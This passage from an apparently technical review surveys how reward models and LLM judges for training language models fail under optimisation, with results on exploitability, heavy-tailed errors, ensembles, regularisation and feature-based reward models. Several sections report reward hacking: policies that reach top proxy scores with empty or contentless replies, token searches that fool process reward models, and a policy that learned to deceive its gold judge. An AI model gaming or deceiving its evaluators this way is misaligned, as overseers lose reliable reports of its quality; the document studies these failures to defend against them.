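Comparing reward models that share a language model avoids this difficulty. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, built two kinds of reward model from the same network, with the same data and loss. An explicit reward model, the standard kind, adds a layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. An implicit reward model uses the DPO score, which is β times the increase in the response's log-probability and so depends on the probability of each token.

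Researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward models were usually more accurate on responses like those in training and on paraphrased or translated versions of them. The implicit ones did equally well or better on new subjects (mathematics and code).

This happens because one training example affects the scores of other responses differently in explicit and implicit reward models. Suppose training raises the score of "Yes, definitely". In an explicit reward model, the score of "Certainly, no doubt" is likely to rise too, because the effect depends mainly on how similar the network's internal representations of the two responses are. In an implicit reward model, training makes the tokens "Yes" and "definitely" more probable. Probabilities must add up to one, so the tokens of the paraphrase can become less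 probable, and its score may fall even though it means the same thing.

Razin, Lin and colleagues also tested another explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They proved that learning to write them isn't necessary. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), so a negligible probability can stay negligible. They confirmed this on a puzzle whose solution is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model recognised valid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit one's 98.0%, but never wrote a valid route.

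The two kinds of reward model have almost the same number of weights, and neither can represent an obviously wider range of functions. The difference in what they learned must therefore come largely from how training selects among those functions. Two reward models can differ in their use of surface cues even when they are about equally expressive, though expressiveness may still matter in other cases.

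### Too many functions, or a preference for simple ones

The alternative to the expressiveness explanation is that networks tend to learn whichever useful feature is easiest to compute. Suppose length predicts 70% of labels, and quality predicts 90% but takes far more computation. A small network that can't compute quality will rely on length. A large one can learn both, and training on pairs where the two conflict will make it rely more on quality. The small network's error therefore comes from too little expressiveness. If length and quality never conflict in the data, training won't discourage either network from using length, and both will probably use it.

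Shrinking a network removes complicated functions first, and the ability to count words is among the last it loses. A designer who lists the permitted features can exclude length, even though it is simple to compute. Rafailov and colleagues' finding is therefore a good argument against using small networks as a safeguard, but a weak one against restrictions that target particular cues.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by planting two artificial cues that predict the labels equally well. One would be easy to compute, such as a particular opening word, and the other hard, such as whether the number of sentences is a multiple of three. The reward models would differ only in how many weights training can change. Researchers could then add or remove each cue in a response and record how the score changes.

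If the size of the class matters most, reliance on both cues should grow as more weights become trainable. If simplicity matters most, the reward models should rely on the easy cue at every setting and largely ignore the hard one. In that case, using a better pretrained network of the same size should also reduce reliance on the easy cue, because quality would be easier for it to recognise. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs would not reveal these effects, because the cues would predict those labels too.

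## Errors that appear only under optimisation

A spurious feature such as length distorts the scores of ordinary responses, so well-designed test pairs can expose it. Other errors affect responses that the starting policy almost never produces. These errors barely show up in such a test and do harm only once optimisation reaches those responses.

### Exploitability and average error

The *exploitability* of a reward model is how much proxy reward a search can gain without increasing gold reward. It depends on both the search and the reward model. It differs from average error, which measures how far off the scores are on the responses a policy writes before optimisation. An example from Wahi with five possible outputs shows how much the two can differ.

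| Output | Starting probability | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1 |

On the starting policy's outputs, the proxy is off by only 0.05 on average. Selecting the output with the highest proxy reward from a batch of 8 raises the gold reward from 0.31 to 0.68, because c is selected most often. Increasing the batch to 100 raises the proxy reward from 0.78 to 0.95 but lowers the gold reward to 0.29, because nearly every batch then contains d or e, which the proxy overrates. A proxy that underrated every output by 0.3 would have about six times the average error, but best-of-n could not exploit that error, because the proxy would still rank every output correctly.

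In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how easily process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole, can be exploited. They took eight flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems and searched for up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the score without fixing the mathematics. Against a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, the search raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens raised the scores of solutions to eight new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Against the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the best result was a rise from 0.29 to 0.35. The larger model was much harder to exploit, at least by this search.

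### Selecting on a noisy score

If a proxy's errors are unrelated noise, the gold reward still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. The rate depends on two variances. Write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the gold reward and X an independent error, both following bell curves and measured from their averages. A response with proxy score u then has an expected gold reward of

E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

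where σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of the gold reward and the error. With equal variances, half of each proxy gain is real. If the error has nine times the variance of the gold reward, only a tenth is.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, derive what this means for best-of-n. The response with the highest proxy score has an expected gold reward of

σ_V · m(n) / √(1 + σ_X²/σ_V²)

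where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. A perfect scorer would achieve σ_V · m(n). With equal variances, selecting on the proxy therefore achieves 1/√2, or 71%, of the best possible gain. If both variances are 1, the gold reward rises by 1.25 under best-of-16 and by 2.29 under best-of-1,000, while the proxy score rises by twice as much.

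Neither formula predicts a decline in gold reward, however large the noise, because m(n) always grows with n. Letting V and X be correlated does little to explain a decline. If they jointly follow a bell curve, the gold reward falls as the proxy score rises only if gold reward and proxy score are already negatively correlated among ordinary responses, and then optimisation would do harm from the start. The remaining explanation is errors that change with the kind of response, such as those that grow far from the training data.

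*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which optimisation can do harm even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. The gold reward has a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored without error. Accepting only responses with a proxy score of at least 1 gives an average gold reward of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers that average to 0.34. Only one response in 740 has a gold reward of 3 or more, and about 37 times as many near-average responses pass the threshold because error raised their scores.

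### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than t points with probability 1/t³. One response in a million is then overrated by more than 100 points. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time gains at least one point of proxy reward on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the original policy. It can gain as much with a divergence of only 0.002 nats by writing responses overrated by more than 10,000 points once in every 10,000 responses. With ever larger and rarer errors, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. The gold reward stays at its starting level because almost all of the policy's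 responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, writing responses overrated by more than 100 points 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of about 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for independent errors with light tails like these, the gold reward keeps growing as the penalty weakens, provided that the gold reward has no upper limit.

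Limiting the range of the errors removes the problem. Wahi shows that if all errors lie within a range of width M, optimisation can widen the average gap between proxy and gold reward by at most M√(KL/2), which is 0.1M when the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. If the gold reward is also bounded, a developer can limit the errors by capping the reward model's output, which barely restricts the features the network can use. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort the reward when real outcomes, such as trading profits, have heavy tails.

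Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chat-model responses roughly followed a bell curve, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A directed search for high-scoring strings found little to exploit, since a policy that used the best string 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 points. They therefore think that the decline Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on a response's true quality. They accept that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them even if the open ones do not.

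### Directions the training data never varied

Yu and colleagues also propose a source for the noise in a proxy. In their model, a response is a list of d features, and both the gold and the proxy reward are weighted sums of those features. The training data varies in only k independent directions, and the gold reward depends only on those. The proxy matches the gold reward in those k directions, but it also gives weight to directions in which the training data never varied. The policy's responses do vary in these other directions, so their proxy scores contain an error unrelated to quality.

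More expressiveness does harm in this model if it lets the proxy put weight on more unvaried directions. Suppose the gold reward has a variance of 1 and each unvaried direction adds 0.1 to the variance of the error. With 10 unvaried directions, best-of-n achieves 71% of the best possible gain, and with 90 it achieves 32%. A reward model restricted to the k informative directions would achieve the full gain, but in practice nobody knows which those are.

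This model explains why some optimisation is wasted, but not why the gold reward would decline, since the gold reward still rises with n. The error also depends on where training starts. Gradient training never changes a linear model's weights in directions along which the data doesn't vary, so a linear reward model whose weights all started at zero would have no such error, however many features it had. But a pretrained network already responds to many features before it sees any preference labels.

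### The worst case and what a search finds

A larger class of reward models can include worse models than a smaller one, but this harms the policy only if training produces one of those models and optimisation then leads the policy to behaviour that the model scores wrongly.

Tiwari and colleagues show that whether a reward model's errors appear can depend on the search method. Their token search failed on a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from another family, where adding 100 tokens to flawed solutions lowered their score from 0.66 to 0.44. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy against the same reward model. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0 and the share of correct answers fell to zero. The reward model penalises wrong steps but does not require progress, and the policy had learned to write replies with no mathematics in them.

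Reinforcement learning also exploited the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but in a different way. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average reward from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. They didn't train a policy against the larger model in that family, so its resistance to the token search may not extend to reinforcement learning.

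Restricting the search doesn't guarantee safety either. Wahi considers a search that can only shift probability along a fixed scale from output a to output e, and only by a limited amount. This limit protects the policy from errors far from its starting point. With the proxy in the table, the search ends at a gold reward of 0.60, while best-of-n approaches 0.10 as n grows. But the limit doesn't protect the policy from an error close to its starting point. With a second proxy that overrates the common output a, the same search lowers the gold reward from 0.31 to 0.04.

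### Judges that reason before they score

A language-model judge that reasons in text can represent more scoring functions than one that answers immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two as training signals in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

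The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, of up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, then used the gold judge to score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

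Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached their judge's maximum score of 9 while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges generally delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score before it, much as larger proxies did for Gao and colleagues. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 outputs of one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of doing what users asked. The same kind of output deceived GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena Hard benchmark, which preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions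 to warn against the trick did not stop it.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not reveal these differences. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, imitated gold reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising, through deception |
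| 8B, imitated gold reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Showed reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Showed reward hacking |

The result partly supports the case against expressive reward models. The policy that deceived the gold judge was of little use, and its failure was harder to notice than the others. When training with a non-reasoning judge, a developer tracking the gold score would have seen it collapse and could have gone back to the checkpoint where it peaked. With the reasoning judges, the developer would have seen the score improve steadily.

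But the last two rows of the table show that expressiveness was not enough to produce this outcome. Those judges could represent the same functions as the ones above them, but they were not trained on the gold judge's reasoning, and training against them led to ordinary reward hacking. The most likely explanation is that the judges that did imitate this reasoning picked up the gold judge's weaknesses, so it overrated the same outputs they did. They were better proxies for the gold judge, matching its score even on strange outputs, but the gold judge was itself a poor substitute for people.

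The length of the reasoning also mattered. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter versions of the gold judge's reasoning. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring suffered more reward hacking than one that wrote about 200, and neither matched the original, which wrote nearly 1,000. Size mattered too. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge gave a higher peak and a milder decline than its non-reasoning counterpart, but it did not prevent the decline. More reasoning thus brought the proxy closer to its gold judge, which is useful only to the extent that the gold judge is trustworthy.

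### Robustness tests across sizes

Training a policy against every reward model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers test robustness on fixed examples. For *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs, about two thirds of them on law and compliance. Each pair contains a good response and a flawed one, such as a legal answer with its necessary caveats removed. In the legal pairs, the two responses are almost equal in length. The researchers tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs.

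| Reward model | Parameters | Good response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% |

The largest model came third, behind one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. But the models also differ in their training data and underlying language models, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of size. The two InternLM2 models are a better comparison. The larger one scored ten points higher, although it did worse on some kinds of flaw.

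A reward model's robustness can also change a great deal while its size stays the same. Liu, Bo and colleagues estimated how flawed responses shifted a reward model's internal activity, then removed the matching component from the weights of its final layer. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53% to 86%. But the benchmark covers only flaws its builders thought of, and training a policy against the reward model may expose others.

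In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training a policy with a 72-billion-parameter judge that compared each answer with a reference solution. During training, the policy collapsed into very short responses with no real content, which the judge kept accepting. The researchers then tried ten such responses on other judges, using five sets of questions.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the error rate rose, fell and rose again as the judges got larger. The 0.5-billion-parameter judge accepted the fewest empty responses, but it was nearly useless because its verdicts matched people's barely more than chance would predict. Acceptance was higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low at 7 and 14 billion, and high again at 32 and 72 billion. On average, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 12.6% of empty responses and the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 66.8%,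 even though the larger judge agreed more closely with people on ordinary answers.

This is the clearest case in which a larger judge was both more accurate and more exploitable, but Zhao and colleagues did not establish the cause. A small change in the training data removed the problem without making the larger judge less expressive. The researchers fine-tuned judges of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 contentless openings marked as wrong. Both judges then accepted fewer than 1% of the empty responses on average, and their verdicts still agreed closely with people's.

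When Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason before giving a verdict and took the majority of five verdicts, the share of empty responses accepted fell from 67% to 51% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but rose from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Because they introduced reasoning and voting together, it is unclear which made the smaller judge easier to fool.

### Ensembles and pessimism

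Some remedies keep the expressive reward model but make the search rely less on its scores. One is to use an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. A developer can average their scores, or take the lowest so that a response has to do well under all of them.

Under the noisy-selection formula, half of each proxy gain is real when a single reward model's error has the same variance as the gold reward. Averaging four such models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, so 80% of the gain is real. But if half of the error variance is common to all four, only 62% is real, and adding more models cannot raise this share above 67%. Reward models trained on the same labels are likely to share errors, such as a preference for long answers. Yu and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not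 eliminate it, and add that training several large reward models is often too expensive.

Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs fewer resources, based on *pessimism*, which means marking down any option whose value is uncertain. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on the policy's ordinary responses. Its predictions are poor for unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. They prove that, in their linear model under idealised conditions, the shortfall from the best possible response stops growing with n. Since the best possible gain keeps growing, the share of that gain achieved approaches 100%, compared with 71% for plain best-of-n with equal variances.

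The method was tested by choosing among n answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, with n up to 512. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains a range of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
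| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Pessimism removed most of the decline on GSM8K, which supplied the prompts for training the second network. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than correcting it. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. The penalty favours familiar-looking answers, and in the example that Yu and colleagues examine, it favoured one that followed the required format. The penalty could also lower the score of an excellent answer that looks unusual. The experiments also leave the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning could teach a policy to write bad answers that look familiar.

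The second network worked better when it was less expressive. Full-sized versions predicted the reward model's activity more accurately than lightweight ones, but at the largest n they led to 78% to 80% correct answers, compared with 81% to 82% for the lightweight versions. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the full-sized networks also predicted the activity well on unusual responses, so they did not flag them.

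## Limiting a learned reward model by regularisation or named features

Ensembles and pessimism correct a reward model's scores after training. A developer can also limit what the model learns from the labels during training. Regularisation does this by adding a penalty to the loss while keeping the whole network. A stricter method is to name the features the model may use and fit only their weights to the labels.

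### A price on information

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, used a technique called an information bottleneck. Their network summarises each response as a list of numbers, adds random noise to each number, and computes the score from the noisy list alone. Training minimises

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + β · [KL(winner) + KL(loser)]

Here β sets how heavily information is penalised, and is separate from the weight of the penalty on the policy. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of a response's noisy numbers is from a standard normal distribution. For a single number with mean μ and noise of standard deviation s, it is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²).

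A number with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every response carries no information and incurs no penalty. If the network instead uses the number to record whether a response contains an emoji, with μ = 2 for yes, μ = −2 for no, and s = 0.1, the penalty is 3.8 nats per response. This is worthwhile only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than β times the penalty. The penalty also discourages score gaps from growing without limit, because a more confident prediction needs more precise information but reduces the loss by less and less.

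However, if length always accompanies quality in the data, the cheapest solution may be to record length and drop quality.

Miao and colleagues trained proxies on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, after flipping a quarter of the labels. When they trained a policy against the standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward rose. With the bottleneck, both kept rising. On prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, the standard proxy did much worse than on familiar ones, while the bottleneck proxy's performance changed little. Policies trained against larger proxies were still better than those trained against smaller ones, so the bottleneck added to the benefit of size.

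They also trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. On helpfulness prompts, the bottleneck policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 12%. Against a standard policy trained with a KL penalty, it won 49% and lost 19.5%. On unfamiliar prompts, it did about as well as a policy trained with another method, which averages the weights of several reward models, winning 30.3% and losing 29.2%.

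### Keeping the ability to write text

The scoring layer that developers add to a pretrained network usually starts out random. Training it can distort what the network learned in pretraining, which hurts accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore kept the network's original text-writing layer next to the new scoring layer and trained both:

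loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss

The simplest version also worked best. Its text loss falls as the network gives the preferred response a higher probability. The reward layer and the text-prediction layer read the same internal representation, so changing that representation to fit the labels is penalised if it makes the text predictions worse.

Yang and colleagues motivate this with a contest between the reward model and an adversarial policy. The reward model minimises its preference loss plus a multiple of the highest penalised reward that any policy could get from it. Under some assumptions, this objective becomes a preference loss plus text losses. But the derivation relates the policy to the reward model by a formula, and in practice the text-writing layer has its own weights, so the derivation doesn't provide a guarantee for the method.

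The table gives accuracy on pairs like those in training and on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Reward model | Familiar, 40,000 labels | HHH, 40,000 labels | Familiar, 400,000 labels | HHH, 400,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new scoring layers only | 63.9% | 68.6% | 63.8% | 66.4% |
| Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 76.8% |
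| With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.2% | 79.8% |

On the unfamiliar test, the text loss with 40,000 labels beat standard training with 400,000. The most restricted reward model, which kept the pretrained network frozen, was the least accurate everywhere. On HHH it trailed the standard model by less than two points with 40,000 labels and by seven with 400,000, because the frozen network gained nothing from the extra data. This is a rare comparison that starts from one pretrained network and varies how much of it training can change, but the figures measure accuracy, not policy quality.

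To test the effect on policies, Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 20,000 labels from a gold model. With 7-billion-parameter proxies and n up to 405, best-of-n sampling reached a gold score of about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score fell with the standard proxy and rose with the regularised one. The regularised proxy still did better when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

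### Fixing the arbitrary zero point

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add an even simpler term to the preference loss:

λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in a pair, so a reward model can score both answers to one prompt around 8 and both answers to another around −3 without increasing the loss. The new term discourages this by penalising the squared average score of each batch, the group of pairs that the network processes in one training step. Over random batches of B pairs, this squared average has a mean equal to the square of the overall mean score plus 1/B times the variance of the pairs' average scores. The term doesn't directly limit the gap within a pair, because scores of 10 and −10 average zero.

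That makes its success somewhat puzzling. Hong and colleagues say it limits individual extreme scores, but under their formula it pushes every score in a batch by the same amount. They did find that it made the size of the network's internal activity much more uniform across responses, and they consider variation in this size the main source of poor generalisation.

Their gold model labelled responses from 17 language models. On new prompts, a standard reward model's rank correlation with the gold model was 0.705 for responses from those 17 models and 0.587 for responses from four others. The regularised reward model agreed best with the gold model on every combination of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses, and its lead grew with network size. When they trained a policy against each reward model, the gold reward levelled off halfway through training with the standard one but kept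 rising with the regularised one.

Results were less favourable on RM-Bench, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a public preference dataset. As λ rose from 0 to 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard pairs, where surface cues mislead, but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy pairs. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%. The reward model apparently relied less on style in general, even where style indicated the right answer. This may still be a good trade-off for training a policy, since optimisation exploits misleading cues. Policies trained with the regularised reward model wrote answers that were 40% shorter, and their win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7%.

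The benefit may not carry over to other settings. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on reward models that judge images as well as text and left it out of the final recipe.

### Fourteen weights on named features

Under all three penalties, the network can still use properties that nobody has named. Go and colleagues' compositional preference models can use only 14 named features, because each model is a weighted sum of them. To measure every feature except length, they prompt a language model to rate the response from 1 to 10 on, for example, whether it is factually correct. They then rescale every feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels, and the result is still a Bradley–Terry model.

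Go and colleagues report GPT-3.5's ratings of two answers to a question about what one can create with Java: a sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the single word "Robots".

| Feature | Sentence | "Robots" | Weight | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 1.69 | −0.57 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
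| Readability | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Considers context | 2.12 | −0.24 | 0.043 | 0.10 |

These five features give a gap of 0.93, or a 72% chance that a labeller prefers the sentence. A reader can see that factuality contributed most, which they couldn't tell from a standard reward model's single score.

A weighted sum has so few weights that the choice of training data hardly matters. Go and colleagues split a dataset into halves of 10,000 comparisons and trained a weighted sum and a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter network on each half. For each kind of model, they used one of the pair to pick the best of up to 256 responses and scored its picks with the other. The two networks' scores diverged as the number of responses grew. The weighted sums' scores stayed close, and about 500 comparisons were enough to make these models stable. This stability doesn't show that they are accurate,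 since two reward models that only counted words would also agree perfectly.

A test with a gold model measures accuracy more directly. The proxy–gold gap grew with n for every proxy, but more slowly for the weighted sums. Go and colleagues also averaged the proxy and gold scores at each n and checked whether the two averages rose together. On HH-RLHF, the rank correlation was 0.93 for the weighted sum and 0.67 for the fine-tuned network built on the same language model. On SHP, a dataset of human-written Reddit replies, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.06, respectively.

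Finally, they had Claude 2 compare the response each reward model picked as the best of 16 with a random one from the same 16. Choosing at random would win half the time.

| Selector | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 3B network | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| 14 features, rated by the same 3B model | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| 14 features, rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Smaller network fine-tuned on far more data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

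On HH-RLHF, the weighted sum clearly beat the network that used the same language model. On SHP, the difference of 0.016 is less than half of either figure's standard error, which is too small to tell which did better. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single run.

### Where the gain came from

A large language model still computes 13 of the 14 features, so the restriction applies only to how the reward model combines them. The results suggest that the language model's ratings matter more than how they are combined. Asking the 3-billion-parameter model only whether a response was helpful gave a win rate of 0.707 on HH-RLHF, which achieved about three quarters of the improvement over the fine-tuned network. The best six features reached 0.754 and all 14 reached 0.742, a difference well within the margin of error.

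Go and colleagues suspect that their dataset was too small to train the standard network well. A fine-tuned network with more data had the highest win rate on HH-RLHF (last row of the table), which supports this. Yang and colleagues' results are also consistent with it, because their frozen network's disadvantage grew with the number of labels. Hard restrictions therefore seem most useful when labels are scarce.

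Better ratings also improved the reward, even though the formula that combined them stayed equally simple. When Go and colleagues increased the rating model from 80 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the same 14 features, the win rate rose steadily.

### When a named feature is badly measured

A named feature may not measure what its name describes. One answer in Go and colleagues' examples wrongly attributes the Mona Lisa to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 rated its factuality 0.28 standard deviations above average, and its level of detail as high as that of a correct answer.

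Poor measurement also distorts the weights of other features. Suppose people care only about accuracy, and a confident tone correlates at 0.6 with accuracy in the training data. The rating model measures tone perfectly, but its accuracy ratings contain as much noise as signal. If we predict people's judgments from the two ratings using linear regression, which is simpler than logistic regression, accuracy gets a weight of 0.39 and tone gets 0.37, because tone carries some of the information about accuracy that the noisy rating misses. A policy that makes its tone three standard deviations more confident then gains 1.1 points without becoming any more accurate. Collecting more preference labels would only make the estimates of these two weights more precise, whereas measuring accuracy better would shift weight away from tone.

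It is risky to treat the weights as a description of what people value, because they can change with the model that supplies the ratings. Readability had a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5's ratings and −0.120 with the smaller model's, although both sets of weights predicted the same people's choices. Helpfulness fell from the largest weight to one of the smallest. Many of the features overlap, so regression can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions.

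An optimiser can also raise the ratings without improving the qualities they name. The language-model judges that accepted empty answers show how far the two can diverge. A developer would at least see which rating was rising. Go and colleagues plotted each feature as n increased and found that detail rose more than readability. But if the policy has learned to raise the factuality rating without being more accurate, the plot will still show factuality improving.

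### Longer lists and flexible weights

A list of features written by hand may leave out something that matters. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for features in four steps.

1. GPT-4o compares each text with five others from the dataset and proposes five features that set it apart.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar proposals, and one from each group goes forward.
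3. The method discards features that appear in fewer than 5% of texts.
4. It then adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most helps a language model to predict the original texts.

None of these steps uses labels showing which response won. Bravansky and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate responses on the chosen features and fitted weights to preferences as before. Win rates again compare the selected response with a random one.

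| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues' 14 | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| Top 5 discovered | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| Top 14 discovered | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| Top 50 discovered | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

The discovered feature sets are a close test of expressiveness, because a weighted sum of 50 features can represent everything that a weighted sum of the first five can. With more features, the reward model predicted unseen human choices better on both datasets but did not select better responses. On SHP, the win rate fell by 13.5 points when the number of features rose from 14 to 50.

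Bravansky and colleagues noticed that the five-feature model was also the most stable on SHP, and they suggest that longer lists fit noise. Noise can't be the full explanation, since accuracy on unseen pairs kept rising. The change in the source of the text may matter more. The SHP pairs contain replies written by people, but the candidate responses came from a small language model, so the extra features may have captured something true only of Reddit replies. The evidence is limited to one clear drop on one dataset, with no margins of error, and no policy was trained.

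A reward model can also gain flexibility by weighting attributes differently for each prompt. ArmoRM, an influential design from 2024, predicts separate ratings for attributes such as correctness, verbosity and safety, and a small gating network sets the weight of each rating based on the prompt. Unlike fixed weights, this lets safety count most for a dangerous request and correctness count most for a mathematics question. Rubric methods go further by using new criteria written for each prompt. In ArmoRM, people can still see how much each rating contributes to the final score, but the gating network learns from preference labels and could pick up accidental patterns in them.

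Hong and colleagues chose ArmoRM as their gold model, partly because it reportedly resists various biases. ArmoRM scores responses using a weighted list of attributes, so their gold scores would not reflect a preference that no such list captures.

### Reading a network after training

Sparse autoencoders can turn a reward model's score into a readable sum of features without anyone choosing the features in advance. The autoencoder approximates the network's activity just before the final layer as a sum of features. Because the final layer is linear, the score is then approximately a weighted sum of those same features.

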